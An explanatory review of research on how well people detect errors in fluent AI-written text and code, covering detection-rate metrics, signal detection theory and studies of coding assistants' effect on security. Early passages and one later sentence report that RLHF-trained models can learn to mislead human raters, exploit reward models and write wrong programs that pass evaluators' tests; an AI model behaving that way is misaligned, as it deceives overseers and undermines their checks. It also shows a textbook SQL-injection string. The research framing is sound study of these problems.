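# How often people catch errors in fluent AI-written code and text

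## What a detection rate measures

A detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators mark as wrong. It is the main measure researchers use when they study how often people catch mistakes in text and code written by large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. Developers train these models on books, web pages and source code to estimate which fragment of text is likely to come next, and the models write by repeatedly adding a likely fragment. Programmers, scientists, doctors, lawyers and consultants use them to write drafts, which they then have to check because the drafts contain mistakes.

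Mistakes in AI-written code and text are hard to spot partly because a model uses the same procedure and tone when it has to guess. The layout of a legal citation appears constantly in its training text, but the page number of a minor judgment may appear once or never. A model that lacks the page number fills the gap with something that looks likely, and the result is as tidy as a real citation. Researchers call a plausible but false output of this kind a hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a statistical argument that a model that predicts text well should produce some hallucinations even under ideal conditions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds that they persist partly because most of the tests developers use to compare models give a guess a better expected score than an admission of uncertainty. Fluency, meaning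 how smooth, well formed and confident an output reads, is therefore weak evidence that the output is correct.

In a further stage of training, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at several answers to the same request and say which they prefer. Developers use those preferences to train a separate program, the reward model, to predict how much a person would like any given answer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. But the reward model learns what people approve of, which can differ from what is right, and *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that models can exploit the difference.

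Suppose a rater compares a wrong but confident answer to a medical question with a right but hesitant one. If the rater misses the mistake and prefers the confident answer, training makes answers like it more common, whereas catching the mistake would have made them rarer. The same survey cites a 2022 experiment in which people judging machine-written summaries missed over half of the critical errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared training on an imperfect reward with training on a reward given only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. The share of wrong outputs that people approved rose much less with the correctness reward.

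### Two hundred outputs

To say that an evaluator missed an error, a researcher needs a ground truth, an independent standard for judging whether the output is right. This may be a set of tests for a program, the consensus of experts for a diagnosis, or a legal database for a citation. These standards are imperfect. For example, a program can pass all its tests and still contain a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Many researchers avoid part of this problem by inserting the mistakes themselves, so that they know where each one is. These seeded errors may be easier or harder to see than the ones a model makes on its own.

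The miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts as right, or 100% minus the detection rate. Some papers, including "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" (2024), call this the false positive rate because they treat approval as the "positive" result, which is confusing for anyone who reads across fields. The false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the evaluator marks as wrong. The base rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong, so it describes the material rather than the evaluator.

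Suppose that 20 of 200 outputs are wrong, a base rate of 10%, and that an evaluator has a detection rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 15%.

| | Evaluator rejects | Evaluator approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Right outputs | 27 | 153 | 180 |
| Total | 39 | 161 | 200 |

The evaluator catches 12 errors, misses 8 and rejects 27 good outputs. That makes 165 of 200 verdicts correct, an accuracy of 82.5%. Someone who approved everything without reading it would score 90%. Accuracy alone can therefore rank a careful reader below someone who reads nothing, and this happens most easily when errors are rare.

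The share of rejections that are correct also depends on the base rate. Only 12 of the 39 rejected outputs, about 31%, were wrong. If half of 200 outputs were wrong, the same evaluator with the same skill would catch 60 errors and reject 15 good outputs, so 80% of her rejections would be correct. But 40 of the 125 outputs she approved would be wrong, nearly a third, compared with one in twenty before.

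Researchers who run reading experiments usually plant far more errors than a user of a good current model would meet. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), 24 people judged 15 answers to reasoning questions, produced with GPT-5 in August 2025, and seven of the answers contained a planted error. This design is sensible, since a study with errors in only one of every fifty answers would need a great many participants to measure detection. But people who meet errors in nearly half the answers may well read differently, so the detection rate may not carry over to ordinary work.

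### Sensitivity and threshold

Two evaluators can be equally good at telling right from wrong and still have very different detection rates. Signal detection theory explains why, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) sets out the standard version. Applied to checking, the theory assumes that each output arouses some degree of suspicion in the evaluator. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some errors look fine and some good work looks odd. The evaluator rejects every output that arouses more than a certain level of suspicion, called the threshold. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs above the threshold, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs above it.

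Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the averages of the two sets, counted in standard deviations:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at 0, higher proportions positive and lower ones negative. For the evaluator above, z(60%) is about 0.25 and z(15%) is about −1.04, so d′ is about 1.29. An evaluator who cannot tell correct outputs from incorrect ones at all has a d′ of 0, whatever share she rejects.

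The threshold has its own measure, c, which is the average of the two z values with the sign reversed. For our evaluator c is about 0.39. A positive value means a lenient threshold, one that lets an output pass unless it looks clearly bad, and a negative value means a strict one. (In the textbooks a "liberal" observer is one who is quick to report a signal. When the signal is an error, that is the strict evaluator.)

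Now suppose that a colleague detects 85% of errors with a false alarm rate of 40%. She catches 17 of the 20 errors, but she also rejects 72 good outputs, and her accuracy drops to 62.5%. Her d′ is again 1.29, so she distinguishes errors from good outputs as well as the first evaluator does but rejects outputs more readily. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed error does compared with the time lost to a needless second look, and the answer will differ between code that protects a bank and a party invitation.

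Confusing sensitivity with threshold leads to wrong remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov give the example of factory inspectors, who often find fewer faulty items as a shift wears on. The usual cause is a change in threshold, so remedies for failing sensitivity would not help. Stanislaw and Todorov also describe how radiologists were puzzled by their disagreements over the same X-rays until researchers traced part of the disagreement to different thresholds.

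A detection rate alone can miss a large change in how often evaluators flag correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. Each recommendation came with an account of the recommender's own checks, and the researchers varied how detailed it was. The detection rate stayed between 99% and 100%, but in the most affected model the false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96% as the account grew longer. Because the evaluators were language models, the experiment is not evidence about people.

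d′ has limits of its own. It is independent of the threshold only if suspicion follows a normal curve for both kinds of output, with the same spread in each. Plain yes-or-no verdicts give no way to test this, and Stanislaw and Todorov regard the assumption of equal spread as particularly doubtful. A detection rate of exactly 0% or 100% also gives an infinite z, so researchers nudge such figures slightly before they calculate. Above all, d′ needs a false alarm rate, and a study that showed people only wrong outputs cannot supply one.

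Research on human oversight of AI has begun to use this approach. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who must detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) uses it to examine what can stop an overseer from noticing the relevant cues, including poor interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training.

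### What people actually had to do

Studies that headlines sum up as "people can't spot AI mistakes" often gave participants quite different tasks. Some asked who wrote the text. This task measures authorship recognition, which need not involve errors, since both people and machines can write true or false sentences. Studies of scientists reading machine-written abstracts often measure this.

In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) asked 697 people whether tweets were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. Asking the same people both questions makes the comparison unusually clean. The tweets covered subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth, and were written either by Twitter users or by GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. Participants correctly identified about 90% of the false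 tweets and 78% of the true ones, but they scored 50% on authorship, the same as chance. They recognised 63% of the human tweets as human and 37% of GPT-3's as machine-written. They were therefore equally likely to call a tweet human whoever had written it, which gives a d′ of zero.

That paper's title refers to a smaller finding, that participants believed GPT-3's false tweets a little more often than people's false tweets (they caught 89% against 92%). They also believed GPT-3's true tweets more often, 84% against 72%. Those averages give a d′ of about 2.2 for GPT-3's tweets and 2.0 for the human ones, with a more lenient threshold for GPT-3. So participants were readier to believe GPT-3's tweets, whether true or false, and if anything they separated true from false slightly better. The scores were probably high partly because many people already knew the facts on some of the subjects,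 such as the shape of the Earth.

Studies of whether people can recognize AI can also report a d′, so it is important to check what counts as the signal. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a hit means that a participant correctly identified an AI teammate as AI, so a low d′ in that study is not evidence of whether people notice mistakes.

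In other studies, including *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, participants judge whether the text is correct, but the scoring can still change the result. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 people rate the accuracy of GPT-3.5 answers on a five-point scale. The answers were correct, contained subtle inventions or contained glaring ones. The researchers counted an error as detected only if the participant chose one of the two lowest ratings, so "unsure" counted as a failure. Participants who saw no warning detected 25% of the subtle inventions and 48% of the glaring ones. The other 75% of the subtle inventions include some that participants were unsure about, as well as those they believed.

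An evaluator may also reach a correct verdict for the wrong reason. One who rejected 15% of outputs at random would still catch three of our 20 errors on average. Locating the error is a harder test and closer to what programmers need, because it is hard to repair a fault without knowing where it is. Chen and colleagues count a "right-reason hit" only when the rejection names the requirement that the recommendation broke, and 98% of their models' catches met this standard.

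People can find it hard to spot errors in chatbot responses. In a pilot for *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed each of 21 people one correct response, one that broke a requirement and one with a factual error that contradicted its own source. Six people identified the broken requirement and one identified the factual error. The researchers left factual errors out of the main experiment because so few people found them that differences between groups might not have shown. In that experiment, 180 people used a chatbot to make everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock, and the researchers made two of every three responses break a requirement.

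Finally, a study may measure only the finished work, such as whether the code a programmer hands in is secure or whether a consultant's memo reaches the right conclusion. Employers often want to know this, but the result combines the assistant's error rate with the person's ability to catch errors, repair them and avoid adding new ones. If the assistant gets 20 of 200 tasks wrong and the user catches and repairs 12, 8 faulty results remain. If a better assistant gets only 2 wrong and the user catches neither, 2 remain, so the finished work is better even though the detection rate has fallen from 60% to zero.

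### Whether anyone mentioned errors

A detection rate depends as much on the instructions as on the task. Participants who are asked to judge whether an answer is correct already know that it might be wrong. Someone looking for a flat or writing a function gets no such warning, which leaves the most room for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Zheng and colleagues therefore did not mention errors in their instructions, and they offered a small bonus for careful answers in general. Of the 180 participants, 143 said that in daily life they always or often compared options and checked details when they worked with AI. Yet participants whom the chatbot had first asked about their preferences spent less time reviewing its responses than the others, and more often accepted faulty ones unchanged.

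Nahar and colleagues tested whether a mild hint helps people catch errors. Half of their participants saw a warning with every answer that the responses might contain inaccurate information. Participants detected 32% of subtle fabrications with the warning and 25% without it, and 57% of glaring ones with it and 48% without. The average rating of correct answers barely differed (3.98 without the warning, 4.00 with it). If the warning had only made people more suspicious, they should have rated correct answers lower too, so it seems to have helped them tell correct answers from false ones. However, both groups had to rate the accuracy of every answer, which is itself a strong hint. The experiment therefore shows what a warning adds for people who are already judging accuracy. For people who are not, the effect could be larger, or there could be none, since chatbot users see similar warnings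 every day and may have stopped reading them.

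## Security of code written with an AI assistant

A vulnerability is among the hardest errors to notice in AI-written code, because the program does its job with the flaw in place. The usual textbook example is SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs send requests to a database, and careless code builds the request by pasting whatever the user typed into the middle of it. On a page that looks up students by name, the line might read:

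```
query = "SELECT * FROM students WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

When someone types Maria, the database looks for students called Maria and returns them. When someone types `' OR '1'='1`, the quotation mark at the start closes the name early and the rest becomes part of the command. The database then looks for students whose name is blank or for whom 1 equals 1, which is true of everyone, so the page shows the whole table. The programmer can prevent this by writing a question mark in the command where the name belongs and sending the name separately. The database then treats it as a name whatever characters it contains.

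The unsafe line and the safe one return the same result for Maria and for almost any other name a programmer would think to try. A surname such as O'Brien would make the unsafe line fail, because its apostrophe also ends the name early. Someone who looked into that failure might find the flaw, but few people test with such names. Running the program shows whether it works for cooperative users, but not whether it is safe against input they would never type. Finding the flaw takes a special tool or a reader who knows what to look for, and readers have little reason to look when the suggested code runs on the first attempt.

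### Five tasks with and without Codex

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 33 people an assistant built on Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public source code, and had 14 others do the same tasks without an assistant. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates and 15% were professionals. Both groups had up to two hours and could search the web. Participants knew that security mattered because the researchers introduced the tasks as "security-related programming problems".

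The researchers dropped one of the six tasks from the analysis because its wording was too vague. Two of the researchers graded the answers to the other five as secure, partially secure or insecure, and set aside answers that did not run or that they could not judge.

| Task | Secure, with assistant | Secure, without | Insecure, with assistant | Insecure, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% | 52% | 14% |
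| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | 12% | 29% | 73% | 50% |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 36% | 21% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% | 33% | 43% |

People with the assistant wrote secure answers less often than people without it in every task except the C task. In the encryption task they were much more likely to submit a trivial cipher, such as one that swaps each letter for another. In the signing task the assistant often used a code library whose documentation warns that it is insecure. One participant received such an answer with a line missing, used the error messages to work out what to add, wrote tests that passed and submitted the code. The participant was careful by ordinary standards, but the tests checked only whether the signature worked.

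In the folder task, the program had to refuse any file outside a folder called "/safedir". The assistant often suggested checking whether the file's path began with those characters, which looks right but can fail. The path "/safedir/../secrets" passes this check, but ".." means "go up one level", so the path leads out of the folder. A symbolic link, a file that points to another file elsewhere, also gets past the check. Participants who avoided these mistakes either already knew about them or found out on the web, and Perry and colleagues suggest that people with an assistant may have searched the web less.

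Researchers conventionally call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. Several of the comparisons met this threshold, including those for insecure answers to the encryption task (p = 0.017) and secure answers to the signing task (p = 0.039). But the groups were small, and in the signing task the 3% is one person and the 21% is three.

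Perry and colleagues also report inconsistent results for the database task. In the text, they report that 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the control group wrote code open to SQL injection, a significant difference (p = 0.041). In their table of results, 21% of the control group is listed as writing insecure code, which for this task they define as code open to SQL injection. If the table is right, three people in the control group wrote such code instead of one, and the difference would no longer be significant.

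The researchers also ran a regression for each task, controlling for whether participants were students, how long they had been programming and whether they had taken a security class. None of the five effects of having the assistant was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Across all tasks combined, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with the assistant as without (p = 0.056), which narrowly misses the usual threshold. The regressions show a fairly consistent tendency toward less secure code, in a small sample of mostly students using a model from 2022. This is weaker evidence than the phrase "significantly less secure code" in the paper's summary suggests.

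### Studies that found little or no harm

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) had already reported a different result in *Lost at C*. They gave 58 students two weeks to write a shopping list program in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand and easily make dangerous mistakes. Half of the students saw suggestions from a smaller Codex model as they typed. Three of the researchers spent 66 person-hours reading the programs for security bugs, without knowing which students had seen suggestions.

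Sandoval and colleagues used a non-inferiority test, which checks whether the assisted group was worse by more than a tolerable margin, not whether the two groups differed. They set the margin at 10% and counted severe bugs per line of code. Among functions that compiled, they could rule out an excess above 10% (p = 0.04). Among functions that also passed the basic tests, they narrowly could not (p = 0.06), although the assisted students averaged 22% fewer severe bugs per line. Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, cite the study as showing 10% more bugs with an assistant, but the 10% is the margin Sandoval and colleagues chose in advance.

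The comparison also depends on how bugs are counted. Assisted students wrote more code, 281 lines on average against the control group's 248, and had slightly fewer severe bugs per line. But they had slightly more severe bugs per function that passed the tests, 2.24 against 2.14.

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2023) had 25 students and professionals write two C programs, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. Seventeen people produced valid solutions to both problems. Eight wrote the more secure program with Copilot and nine without it, and the average security scores were 65.2 with Copilot and 66.3 without. The researchers acknowledge that the problems differed in difficulty, taking 43 and 27 minutes on average, and that this may have affected the results.

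The largest and newest of these studies is *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers hired 159 developers through the freelancing site Upwork and assigned 53 to work without AI, 53 to use the free version of Google's Gemini and 53 to use the paid version. Each developer built part of a Python web application in which users register, log in, and add and delete links. The researchers told everyone to pay attention to security, then scored the code, giving one point for each of five vulnerabilities it avoided.

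The five were SQL injection, insecure password storage, cross-site scripting, cross-site request forgery, and failure to check that input has the right form. In cross-site scripting, text that an attacker submits runs as code in other visitors' browsers. In cross-site request forgery, a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user didn't intend.

Among the 138 developers whose programs worked, the average score was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. The differences favoured the assistant but were not significant (p = 0.077 across the three groups).

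Programming experience had a significant effect. Jost and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.43 in their text but 1.23 in their table, so a developer with about five more years of experience than another had 43% or 23% higher odds of avoiding a vulnerability. The effect was modest either way, and the whole model explained only a small part of the variation in scores.

| Study | Participants | Assistant | Language | Security of the finished code |
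|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues | 58 students | Codex (smaller model) | C | Severe bugs per function passing tests: 2.14 without, 2.24 with |
| Perry and colleagues | 47, mostly students | Codex (larger model) | Python, JavaScript, C | Fewer secure answers with the assistant in four of five tasks |
| Asare and colleagues | 25 students and professionals | GitHub Copilot | C | Average score: 66.3 without, 65.2 with |
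| Jost and colleagues | 159 developers | Gemini, free and paid | Python | Average out of 5: 1.81 without, 2.07 free, 2.26 paid |

### Why the results disagree

The studies disagree less when their results are sorted by language. The evidence of harm comes from Python and JavaScript. Sandoval and Asare used only C, and Perry and colleagues found no clear harm in their C task. In that task, the assistant kept answering in JavaScript or Go, and participants copied none of its output directly into their programs, so it could hardly have made their code less secure.

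The Jost study also used Python, though, so the language cannot be the whole explanation. The assistants differed too. An assistant can lower the security of someone's code only if its suggestions are worse than what that person would have written without it. Sandoval and colleagues tested this by having Codex write the shopping list program with no human help. The code that compiled had about 2.0 severe bugs per function, against 2.1 for students working alone, so accepting a suggestion did little to make a student's code less secure. In Perry's tasks, Codex tended to suggest weak ciphers and database queries built by joining strings, while the control group could find safer methods on the web.

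In the Jost study, developers who used Gemini left their code open to SQL injection less often than those without AI, the reverse of what Perry and colleagues found. The share was 21% without AI, 7% with free Gemini and 14% with paid Gemini. One participant misremembered the placeholder symbol for a database request and "corrected" Gemini's version, then discovered that Gemini had been right. Klemmer and colleagues mention a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions from Copilot had fallen from about 37% to 27%. These studies used models that developers have since replaced, so the harm or benefit of current assistants may be larger or smaller than their figures show.

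The choice of task can also hide a difference. In the Jost study, 93% to 96% of every group left their code open to cross-site request forgery, and large majorities failed on cross-site scripting and input checks. Scores could therefore differ between groups mostly on the other two vulnerabilities, where Gemini's users did better. The rate of insecure password storage was 40% without AI, 17% with free Gemini and 20% with the paid version. Averaging all five vulnerabilities makes this look like a small general improvement, but the improvement was large on one, smaller on another and almost zero on the rest.

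Small samples also make the results less certain. Perry's control group had 14 people, so one person's answer can move a result by seven percentage points. Asare and colleagues had 17 people to compare. Jost and colleagues calculated beforehand that 159 participants would give them an 80% chance of finding a medium-sized effect if one existed. But their security analysis left out the 21 whose programs did not work, and the differences they observed were smaller than medium. Their result is compatible with either no benefit or a moderate benefit from Gemini. Of the four studies, only Sandoval's used a test designed to rule out harm above a stated size.

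Jost and colleagues excluded seven control-group participants who admitted using AI tools against instructions. They could not check whether the others, who worked remotely on their own computers, had also used AI. Any hidden use would make the groups more alike.

Finally, the researchers gave participants different instructions. Jost and colleagues asked them to pay attention to security, and Perry and colleagues described their tasks as security problems. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), a study of 44 people writing Java with and without Copilot, also draws attention to security, on the grounds that developers need clear prompts to write secure code. Sandoval and colleagues told their volunteers that the study was about how a language model affects writing code, and the tests they handed out checked only that the program worked.

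Telling people to write secure code makes a big difference even without AI. In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017), researchers asked students to write code that stored passwords and told only half of them to do it securely. None of the others thought the task needed a secure solution. Security may therefore be worse at work, with or without an assistant, because developers are often asked only to make a feature function.

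### Confidence in insecure code

Perry and colleagues asked participants to rate the security of each of their answers. Participants with the assistant gave higher average ratings than those without it on all five tasks, although their answers were less often secure on four. Among participants whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 for those who had used the assistant and 2.0 for those who had not.

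People who wrote insecure answers trusted the assistant more than people who wrote secure ones. In the folder task, people with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant's ability to write secure code at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for people with secure answers. In the signing task, the figures were 3.5 and 1.0. But the 1.5 comes from about four people, and the 1.0 is a single rating because only one person with the assistant produced a secure signature.

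Distrust may have made people check more carefully, or people who knew more about security may have both written safer code and had better reasons to doubt the assistant. The copying data fit the second explanation in some tasks. In the database task, participants with security experience copied 7% of the assistant's outputs into their editor, compared with 25% for those without. For encryption the figures were 9% and 22%, but in the signing and folder tasks the two groups copied about equally often. Of the assisted group's secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. This suggests that people reached secure answers mostly by reworking its output, though it is unclear from this figure whether they did so because they had seen the flaw.

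Jost and colleagues did not find the same gap in confidence. On a seven-point scale, developers rated the security of their own code at 5.2 without AI, 5.4 with free Gemini and 5.5 with paid Gemini. All three groups were too confident, since their code avoided about two of the five vulnerabilities on average. Overconfidence about security seems to be common among programmers even without AI, and of the two studies, only the Perry study gives reason to think an assistant adds much to it.

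Some Gemini users gave reasons for their trust that match the earlier study. One trusted the generated code because they did not know enough about security to tell whether it was insecure. Others assumed the paid version was good because it was paid. However, trust ratings for the two versions hardly differed, and 41 participants said they trusted suggestions because they could check them against their own knowledge or other sources.

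### Telling a missed flaw from a new one

The scores in these four studies are for finished programs, so they don't measure how often people caught errors. A programmer who accepts an unsafe database query from the assistant without noticing the flaw gets the same score as one who ignores the assistant and writes the same query herself, although only the first failed to catch an error in AI-written code. A programmer who spots and replaces a flawed suggestion gets the same score as one whose assistant gave a safe answer. Counting the errors that people had a chance to catch requires a record of what the assistant suggested.

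The effect of experience in the Jost study has the same ambiguity. Eleven developers said they used their own knowledge to check Gemini's output, and the researchers suggest that this may be why more experienced people scored higher. But their statistical model estimated a single effect of experience across all three groups, including the one that had no AI output to check, so experienced developers may just write safer code. The researchers collected only the final submissions, so they could not see which suggestions anyone had rejected.

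Two of the studies did keep records. Perry and colleagues recorded the participants' screens, and two of the researchers watched every recording and noted whether the assistant, the web or the participant was involved in each mistake. For every type of mistake, the assistant was involved at least as often as the participant, and for many types it was involved in most cases. This supports the view that many flaws in the assisted group were AI errors that people let through. The researchers acknowledge that the labelling took judgement, and one mistake could have several sources.

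Sandoval and colleagues logged each suggestion that the students accepted and matched it against the finished code. Of the 564 security bugs in the assisted group's programs, 63% were in code the students had typed, 16% were in suggestions they had kept word for word, and 20% were in suggestions they had edited. Students had also typed 60% of the code, so a line from Codex was about as likely to contain a bug as a line from a student. The edited suggestions are the most relevant to detection because the student had looked closely enough to change something, such as a variable name, but had left the bug in.

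The researchers then used the logs to trace one bug, in which a program stores the address of a piece of text instead of making its own copy. The program may later read memory that another part of it has already released. Twenty-four assisted students had this bug in their final code, and for 17 of them it first appeared in a suggestion from Codex. These students saw 230 suggestions containing the bug and accepted 53 (23%).

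Students did not necessarily notice the bug in the other 77%. The assistant offered a new suggestion whenever the student paused for three-quarters of a second, and people dismiss suggestions for many reasons, such as already knowing what they want to type. One student was shown the bug 69 times, accepted it five times and ended up with four copies of it. The figures also leave out everyone whose finished program did not contain the bug, and those students may have been the best at spotting it. When students typed the bug themselves, Codex often suggested it again, because the model continues whatever code it is given. The repeated suggestion can seem to confirm the student's mistake.

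### Assistants that researchers set up to be wrong

Researchers can measure detection more cleanly by controlling what the assistant suggests. In *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior*, Serafini, Yardim and Naiakshina (2025) asked 76 freelance developers to write code for storing passwords. In three of the four conditions, the developers used an assistant that looked like ChatGPT but that the researchers had manipulated to suggest MD5.

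A well-designed website stores only a hash of each password, a scrambled value that it can recalculate at each login but that nobody can easily turn back into the password. MD5 is an old hashing method, and it is so fast that someone who steals the database can try enormous numbers of guesses in a short time. Modern methods such as bcrypt are deliberately slow. A login page built on MD5 behaves just like one built on bcrypt, so the developer has to recognise the name MD5 and know that it is out of date.

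Because the researchers planted the MD5 error, its presence in a finished program is good evidence that the developer let it through. Serafini and colleagues found that developers placed a lot of trust in the assistant's code even though it was insecure. They also tested three kinds of help: prompts to think about security, warnings that the suggestion was insecure, and official guidelines on password storage. *From Preventive to Reactive* (Bappy, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the experiment, reports that developers often accepted the MD5 suggestion without checking it properly and that such help reduced the use of insecure code.

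That is encouraging, and it fits Nahar and colleagues' finding that a warning helped people notice invented facts. But the manipulated assistant offered the developers a bad method, so the experiment has no false alarm rate and cannot show whether the help made them more discerning or just more suspicious. The difference may not matter much for a warning about one particular suggestion, but it determines whether a general reminder beside every suggestion is worth the time it takes.

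*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh et al., 2023) reports an experiment with 30 professional developers. Those whose chat assistant gave insecure suggestions put insecure code into their programs more often than those who used a code-completion tool or no tool.

### Watching engineers work

Serafini's developers knew that their task involved passwords, a strong hint about security. Bappy and colleagues chose everyday tasks and left security out of the instructions. Between November 2025 and January 2026, they interviewed 15 professional software engineers about security and AI tools. They then watched 14 of them code with Gemini 2.5 Pro while thinking aloud. The engineers could choose to add a feature that lets users update their profiles, set up a new project, or fix a file-upload function that mixed up the files of people who uploaded at the same time.

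None of the 14 engineers mentioned security in their first request to the assistant, according to most of the paper (one passage gives the number as 12). They wrote these requests minutes after an interview about security, in which several had described the relevant dangers in detail. The interview should have made them more careful than usual, if it had any effect. Bappy and colleagues conclude that the engineers had the knowledge but did not think to use it when writing the request, and that they had come to treat security as something to check afterwards.

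Most of the 14 participants did not check the code for security afterwards either. Two caught a security problem that the task had not mentioned. One, working on the profile feature, saw at once that Gemini's code took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The other finished the task and then asked Gemini whether any security concerns remained. Gemini's answer included the risk of an attack that overloads the service, which the engineer admitted he had not thought of. The other 12 either did not review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

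Two of the 14 engineers noticed a flaw without a hint. This is not strictly a detection rate, because the engineers worked on different tasks, Gemini wrote different code for each of them, and the researchers did not compare each engineer's findings with a full count of the flaws in that code. The results also gave little support to the idea that experience protects people from missing flaws. The engineer who spotted the profile flaw had about a year and a half of professional experience, and more senior participants missed it. The sample was small and included no one beyond mid-level, so this does not contradict the larger Jost study.

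The engineers in the Bappy study also behaved differently from how programmers say they work. The 27 software professionals whom Klemmer and colleagues interviewed in 2023 and 2024 said they generally mistrusted AI suggestions and checked them much as they would check a colleague's code. Similarly, one engineer in the Bappy study compared the assistant to a junior colleague whose work he had to verify, and most rated their trust in it between 4 and 7 out of 10. Another said of its effect on him that "security considerations take a backseat in my head".

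The two studies had different participants, and Klemmer's averaged nearly 15 years of experience, so some of them may well check as carefully as they say. The coding sessions were also short and had no consequences. One engineer who accepted Gemini's code said he would not have been satisfied with it in his real job. At work, his code would normally go through tests and a colleague's review before release. The sessions could not show how many of the missed flaws those checks would have caught.

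## Finding faults in AI-written code and programming answers

The engineers who accepted Gemini's code in the Bappy study expected tests and a colleague's review to follow. Other researchers have studied that checking stage separately by asking people to judge finished code or answers to programming questions. These researchers usually know which outputs are wrong, so they can measure detection more directly.

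### Reading code and running it

People can check code by reading it and working out what it will do, or by running it on sample inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. Programmers call these trial runs tests. Reading and testing let different errors through. Suppose a programmer asks for a function that says whether a year is a leap year and receives this:

```
def is_leap(year):
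    return year % 4 == 0
```

The leap-year function returns "true" whenever the year divides evenly by 4. It is right for 2023, 2024 and 2000, so even someone who thinks to test the turn of a century may miss the error. But it is wrong for 1900 and 2100, because a year ending in 00 is a leap year only if it divides evenly by 400. A test exposes the error only if it includes a year like 1900, whereas a reader who knows the calendar rule can see that the code doesn't handle century years separately.

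Other errors are easier to find by running the program. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) shows a faulty program that should sort part of a list into ascending order. Its inner loop starts at the beginning of that part when it should start one place after the outer loop's position. A reader can easily miss this because many loops start at the beginning. But in a common version of this sort, the mistake turns the list 1, 2 into 2, 1, so a test with almost any list would reveal it.

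*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who use language models to write code. Most of them found syntax errors, which break the grammar of the programming language, easy to spot, especially in an editor that checks code as they type. They had more trouble when the model had misunderstood the request, made an unconfirmed assumption, or left out an unusual case. Testing is a weak way to catch these errors, because a programmer who forgot an unusual case when she wrote the request will probably forget it again when she chooses the tests. Vulnerabilities get past tests for the same reason. A model trained for human approval may also learn to write wrong programs that pass the evaluators' tests.

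Reading code without running it also has limits. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI asked paid contractors to pick the correct program from pairs that a version of GPT-4 had written for hard programming puzzles. One program in each pair passed the puzzle's full set of tests and the other failed. The contractors had 20 minutes for each pair and could not run any code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the puzzles got harder, and by generating enough attempts the researchers could assemble pairs that the contractors struggled to tell apart. These pairs were unusually difficult by design, so the result shows that people can miss such errors but not how often they do.

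Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) found in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that a GPT-5 reviewer caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could run the code and see the whole project.

### ChatGPT's answers to programmers' questions

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and the asker can mark one answer as accepted. For *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues put 517 of the site's questions to the free version of ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5. They spent about 216 person-hours labelling the replies sentence by sentence, checking them against the accepted answers, documentation and tutorials.

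The researchers found errors in 52% of ChatGPT's answers, counting an answer as incorrect if it misused even a single term. About 54% of the incorrect answers contained a conceptual error, usually because ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. For example, when one person asked why the file upload area on a web page was not working, ChatGPT discussed file paths and other irrelevant matters, but the page needed a small correction to its HTML.

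About 28% of the wrong answers contained faulty code. Only 2% of the code errors were syntax errors, which a computer reports automatically. Nearly half were logic errors, and 39% were misuses of a library or function, sometimes one that did not exist. Someone therefore had to find most of the remaining errors by reading or testing the code.

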